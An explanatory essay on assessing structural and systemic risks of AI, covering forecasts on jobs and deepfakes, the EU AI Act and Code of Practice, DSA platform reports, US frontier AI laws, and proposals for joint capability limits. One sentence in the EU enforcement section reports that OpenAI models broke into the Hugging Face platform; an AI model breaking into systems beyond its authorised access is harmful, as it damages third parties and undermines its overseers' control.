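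Keeping the scenario writers apart from the underwriters is a good idea, because people who have written a vivid story may come to find it likely. Low estimates could also calm exaggerated fears. But the Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, since insurers there mainly estimated losses, not how likely the attack was. The scenario's detail is also a problem, because a bomb on that corner on that morning has almost no chance of happening. The underwriters would have to price all similar attacks together and decide which ones count as similar.

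The proposal also suits sudden disasters better than slow ones. The mathematical model behind it has terms for both gradual change and sudden losses, but the scenarios are meant to supply the sudden losses. An underwriter could price a day when trading agents all sell at once, but would find it much harder to price twenty years in which citizens lose influence over their government.

### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

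Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities. An assessor can then test each policy in many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out this approach, which became known as robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

Suppose a government is preparing for AI's effects on employment. The table gives the total cost of four policies in billions of dollars, including the harm that each fails to prevent. The figures are invented.

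| Policy | Few jobs lost | Jobs lost slowly | Jobs lost quickly | Furthest from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 50 | 160 | 100 |
| Retrain workers now | 30 | 20 | 120 | 60 |
| Pay everyone an income | 90 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Insure workers' wages | 10 | 30 | 75 | 15 |

Wage insurance is at most $15 billion worse than the best policy in each of the three futures, although it is never the best itself. Each of the other policies is at least $60 billion worse than the best in at least one future. A government that was nearly certain of the future would choose differently. If it ruled out slow losses, for example, waiting would cost less on average than insurance as long as the chance of quick losses was below about 10.5 per cent. The experts would then need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on the chance itself.

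Analysts simulate thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common and adjust the policy. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models together, since two models may give very different estimates of damage and still rank the possible measures in the same order.

The results depend on which futures the analysts include. If they leave out a future in which fraud bankrupts the insurance scheme, the scheme will look safer than it is. The approach can also favour expensive precautions against remote dangers, because it gives far-fetched futures as much weight as plausible ones. Analysts still need to judge likelihood roughly to decide which futures to test.

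### Jobs and radiologists

To check an old prediction, an assessor has to ask separately whether its mechanism, size and timing were right, and whether people prevented the outcome because they had been warned. The best-known predictions about AI show where such forecasts go wrong, but they are not a fair sample because they are often the boldest.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. "High risk" meant a probability above 70 per cent that automation was technically possible. They did not predict how many jobs would disappear, though many people read the figure that way.

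The estimate has so far been much too high if read as a forecast of job losses. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and more than 155 million in 2025. The estimate also depended heavily on the method. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) put the American figure at 9 per cent by looking at the tasks that individual workers reported instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike.

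Frey and Osborne were also partly wrong about which skills would protect workers. They expected creative and social skills to do so, and gave writers and developers of software applications an automation risk of about 4 per cent. AI now writes both prose and code, and the clearest signs of reduced hiring are among young people in office jobs exposed to AI. The timing of the prediction can't be fully judged until 2033, two decades after it was made. Policy probably didn't prevent the predicted job losses, since the United States introduced none large enough to save tens of millions of jobs.

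Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

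Hinton was right that AI would become useful for reading scans, and hospitals now use it widely. But reading scans was not enough to replace radiologists, who also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility. Faster reading can even increase demand for radiologists if doctors respond by ordering more scans. Hinton's warning is not why radiologists kept their jobs, but it may have done some harm. A 2019 survey of Canadian medical students found that worry about AI put some of them off radiology. If many had followed Hinton's advice, today's shortage of radiologists would be worse.

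### Deepfakes and feeds

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, as billions of people prepared to vote. That month, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary, and many observers expected far worse to follow.

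Deepfakes appeared in many elections, but researchers found little sign that they changed any result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections.

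Warnings that convincing fakes would become cheap to make were correct, but they overstated the effect fakes would have in 2024. They assumed that a shortage of fakes had been limiting political deception. But people will often accept a misleading caption if they want to believe a false story, and may reject even a perfect video if they don't. The election fault tree has no branch for this willingness to believe. The danger could still grow as fakes improve, so 2024 does not settle how large the effect will be in later elections.

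Prevention may explain a little of the difference. American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. But anyone determined to make a fake could use software without such limits, so these measures were probably not the main reason.

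During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta ran an unusually direct test of the claim that feed algorithms polarise voters. They changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. Some saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the algorithm's order, and others saw about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarisation.

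These results make a large, quick effect on individuals unlikely, but they do not rule out a slow effect or one that works through politicians and friends who also use the platform. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ordinary feed was less harmful than usual. A warning may therefore have weakened the effect that researchers were trying to measure.

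Later experiments on X suggest that the details of the mechanism matter. For ten days, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how many hostile political posts users saw, and those users' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching on X's algorithm moved some of its users' political opinions to the right, while switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which stayed in their feeds afterwards. If Facebook's algorithm had a similar lasting effect, switching it off in 2020 could not have revealed it.

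### Indirect effects foreseen and missed

In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that deepfakes would help liars, because politicians could dismiss real evidence as fake. They called this the liar's dividend, and they had the mechanism right years before the tools were common. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

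The size of the effect is less clear. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The prediction was mainly about video, which seemed the most worrying case, but it has held up least well there. The experiments took place before AI could easily produce convincing video, so the result might be different now.

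Few people seem to have foreseen ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to the chatbot. Programmers were asking ChatGPT instead. They got quicker answers, but those answers were no longer posted online for other programmers to find or for companies to use in training AI models.

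Many warnings before 2022 were about what language models might write, such as spam and false claims. Stack Overflow responded to this danger within days of ChatGPT's release by banning AI-written answers, because too many were wrong. The ban protected the quality of answers but could not stop people from asking fewer questions there. A causal map with an arrow from private chatbot use to public questions might have revealed this problem in time for the site and the AI companies to discuss who would pay for public answers.

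## Who carries out the assessment and what follows from it

Outside researchers worked out how much activity Stack Overflow had lost, but only OpenAI knew what programmers were asking ChatGPT instead. Nobody had a duty to combine the two kinds of information. A structural assessor needs data about many organisations, independence from anyone with a stake in the result, and the authority to make others supply data and respond to the findings.

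| | Data | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Usage logs, test results and release plans, but only their own | Low, since bad findings cost them money | They can change or withdraw their own models |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Usually high from companies, lower from governments | Orders and fines |
| Statistical offices | Surveys and official records that include people who don't use AI | High | They can often compel answers, but have no power over AI |
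| Central banks | Detailed records of banks and markets | High | Strong, but mostly limited to finance |
| Researchers | What is public or what a company agrees to share | High, unless a company pays them | None |

Central banks come closest to having all three, but they have no reason to study hiring or elections in depth. Statistical offices are well placed to find spillovers but can't see what people ask a chatbot. Researchers are free to ask awkward questions but may not know where to look. AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) warns that outside researchers have much less information than others when deciding what to study.

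The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested dividing the work. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk models, because they know their own systems, and outside evaluators to check and challenge those models. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. Developers would give sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies and share the broader findings more widely.

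The workshop also considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independently built models. But the panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies as well as governments.

### What EU law means by systemic risk

In EU financial law, systemic risk is a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the term more narrowly. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a risk is systemic only if it meets three conditions:

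- It is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread widely along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it and their customers.

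The first condition excludes many harms. The pymetrics screening models, for example, were small and built for one purpose, so any harm they did to job applicants would not count. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object that discrimination and false information can cause widespread disruption even when they don't come from the most advanced models. They also point out that finance researchers look for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, whereas the Act ties it to the capabilities of a single model.

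One proposal is to look for systemic risk at four levels: one model that many organisations use, several models that fail together, a model built into a large platform, and a model built into an institution such as a police force or a court. The Act's definition fits the first level best, and only if the model is among the most advanced.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice's safety chapter explains how to comply, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that the duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the focus on the most capable ones.

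### The duties of Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out in full. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A provider may follow the Code or show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

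Under the Code, every provider must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other risks. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. The Code also counts interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk.

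A provider that took these examples seriously could do a good deal of structural assessment. But each additional risk still has to meet the Act's definition. A provider could argue that job losses do not meet it because older models also replace junior staff, so the losses are not specific to the most advanced models.

Measure 3.3 of the Code commits providers to model each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", starting from scenarios of how the harm might occur. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. The Code defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise. This resembles mapping causal pathways, except that every pathway starts from one provider's model. The next measure commits them to estimate each risk's probability and severity, but a word such as "moderate"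 is enough, and a regulator has no way of adding up ten such ratings from ten providers.

Even so, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far above current industry practice.

The Article 55 duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for companies covered by Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026,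 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. After OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who say the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to check them.

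### What platforms found when they assessed themselves

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an earlier EU law, comes closer to requiring a structural assessment. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how the design, operation and use of their services contribute to systemic risk. The law lists four kinds: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to children and public well-being. These risks can come from an ordinary algorithm that ranks posts, not only from an advanced AI model. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, although it lists examples instead of defining the term.

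The results have been disappointing. Meta's first published reports on Facebook and Instagram listed 122 risks in 19 "problem areas", according to Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Disinformation*. It argues that the platforms neglected public debate between elections. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that TikTok's report had eight pages on elections and public debate. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after allegations that included a covert campaign on TikTok. The Commission then opened an investigation into how TikTok had managed such risks, including those from its recommendation system.

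*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European democracy groups Liberties and EPD, examined the next reports from Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. The platforms still blamed harm mainly on "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread false stories, and said little about whether their own ranking systems or the ways they make money also contribute. Their assessments focused on actors, although the law requires them to assess the design of the whole service.

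Liberties and EPD rated Meta and Google "weak" at examining their own design. They rated LinkedIn slightly higher, at "limited", because it considered whether its design might make harm worse, although it largely concluded that its professional focus protects it. The platforms also listed many countermeasures without the figures needed to judge them. If a platform removed 10,000 fake accounts before an election, for example, readers would need to know how many people had seen those accounts' posts and how many saw similar posts after the removal.

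These ratings come from advocacy groups that chose their own benchmarks. Platforms can also remove confidential information before publishing, so a missing figure doesn't prove that nobody measured it. But if outsiders can't see the evidence, they can't use it to correct the assessment.

Independent auditors check the platforms' compliance each year. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that after a negative audit, the platform must correct the problem and be evaluated again. But according to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), the law does not specify how to assess the risks, which rights take priority or which indicators are credible. It is therefore easier for auditors to confirm that a platform followed a procedure than to confirm that it reached the right answer.

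The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, could have set a clearer standard in its first report with the Commission. The report catalogued risks and countermeasures but expressly did not judge whether platforms had complied. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine the platforms' claims critically and use outside research. Such scrutiny also depends on access to data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

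The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the law's record in recent Romanian, German and Polish elections "sobering". Still, the published reports gave critics something specific to challenge, which voluntary statements rarely do.

### American laws and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but three states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe these laws. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) gives the deadlines for the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

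| Law or agreement | Who has the duties | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish safety plans, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
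| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier AI developers | Commission an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors | Teams and auditors due by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

These measures leave out even more structural harm than the EU's. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so a gradual fall in the hiring of beginners would not count.

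Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such limits would directly address the race between developers, but the draft is far from becoming law.

### Harm from many providers, duties on one

Suppose ten providers each supply AI to a tenth of a country's employers, and AI leads employers to hire 10 per cent fewer beginners. Each provider's customers account for a fall of only 1 per cent in national hiring of beginners. If one provider withdrew its model, its customers would switch to the other nine and hiring would barely change. All ten providers could therefore accurately report that their own model makes almost no difference, without reporting the 10 per cent fall.

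The same gap appears when the duty falls on organisations that use AI. From December 2027, the AI Act will require some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights before they start using them. Each organisation will assess only its own use, so if ten of them turn the same person away, none of their assessments will show that the person has no options left.

Writing laws this way makes sense because a duty needs an identifiable holder. A regulator can inspect or fine a company but can't fine a labour market. The provider also knows its model best and can change it. Holding it responsible for its rivals' products would be unfair and would give it an excuse to blame them for problems with its own.

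The answer is to keep the duties on companies and give a public body the duty of looking at all the companies together. The EU did this in finance after the 2008 crisis. Supervisors check individual banks, while the European Systemic Risk Board watches the financial system as a whole. It can issue warnings and recommendations, and recipients of a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not. A similar body for AI could make each provider responsible for reporting how its models are used in each industry, then compare the totals with employment records. Those who wrote the Code's safety chapter asked for something more modest, a foresight unit in the AI Office, because they found that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

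Financial regulators have advantages that AI assessors lack. They can add up debts and capital in euros, and they have learned from years of stress tests what to ask for. Nobody has an equivalent unit for measuring public trust or citizens' influence over their government.

### Choosing a remedy

The causal map helps identify which remedy might work. Where each company would lose by being careful alone, the remedy is a rule that binds them all, as Pennsylvania's permit conditions did, in practice, for self-driving tests. Where a company harms others, liability can give it a reason to be careful, but only if a court can trace the harm to someone. For example, an applicant rejected everywhere may never learn that the employers used the same vendor, let alone prove that the vendor made a mistake.

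Public monitoring is the natural first step where evidence is weak. A statistical office could, for example, add questions about AI to an existing labour survey. Companies may hide problems if reporting them leads to punishment, so the workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks in good faith. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that people in aviation can report dangers without going directly to the regulator.

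Sometimes the best remedy has little to do with AI. The benefits office with a growing backlog of appeals needs more staff or simpler rules. AI regulators need staff too, because new duties will achieve little if nobody has time to read the reports. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The people who wrote the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, with better pay and faster recruitment.

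### Joint limits and antitrust law

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The race models also support a common limit.

The yardstick they suggested is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next in a passage, then:

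perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a perplexity that models may not go below without proof of safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, a company could make its model worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at anything else. He also warned that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Two models could then have the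 same perplexity even though one was far better at carrying out a cyberattack.

This objection to the remedy is structural too, because a limit on one measure changes where companies compete. Using several measures would help, as would having an outside body run the tests. The companies would still have to agree where to set the limits, and a low limit would tend to suit whichever company was ahead.

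AI companies might also break the law by agreeing with each other to slow AI. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

Similar public statements do not amount to an agreement on their own, so the subscribers will need stronger evidence, such as a signed deal on joint limits. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

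The suit could make cooperation harder even if it fails. Public statements are one way for companies to show that they would slow down if others did. If lawyers advise executives to stop making them, each company will know less about what the others would accept.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Relying on guidance seems sensible for sharing test results or incident reports. Limits on development itself would be safer if the government set them by law, because the companies would then be obeying a public rule instead of making a private agreement that could also protect their profits.

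### Slow, costly and political

Critics have reason to doubt that broad assessments are worth the trouble, and Hacker and colleagues review several of their objections. Overlapping laws may make companies produce duplicate or conflicting assessments. Experts from different disciplines can use legitimate methods and still reach incompatible conclusions about the same risk, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between them. Vague terms also give officials wide discretion, which politicians and companies will try to influence.

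Politics has already affected the DSA, which the US government has compared to censorship. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the EU's report repeatedly says the rules do not threaten free speech, and interprets this as a tactical response.

The United States has had similar trouble with technology assessment, the study of a technology's wider effects to inform lawmakers. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, with a governing board split equally between the two parties. The office produced about 750 reports, but critics complained that many arrived too late to influence votes, and some Republicans thought it favoured the Democrats. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

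However, a technology can become harder to change while people wait for better evidence. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

Suppose stopping employers from all relying on one hiring system would cost €1 million before they adopt it and €50 million afterwards. Acting early is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the change is above 2 per cent, but early on nobody can tell whether it is. Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions easy to correct. If the government spent €200,000 on standard contracts that let employers switch vendors, and this cut the cost of a later change to €5 million, the contracts would be the cheapest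 choice on average if the chance were between about 0.4 and 16 per cent. The calculation leaves out the harm done to applicants before a late change, and including it would strengthen the case for acting early.

The same reasoning favours small, revisable assessments over one large report. A yearly report under the DSA could be eleven months old on election day. Most participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted updates when the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable model appears, and not only on fixed dates.
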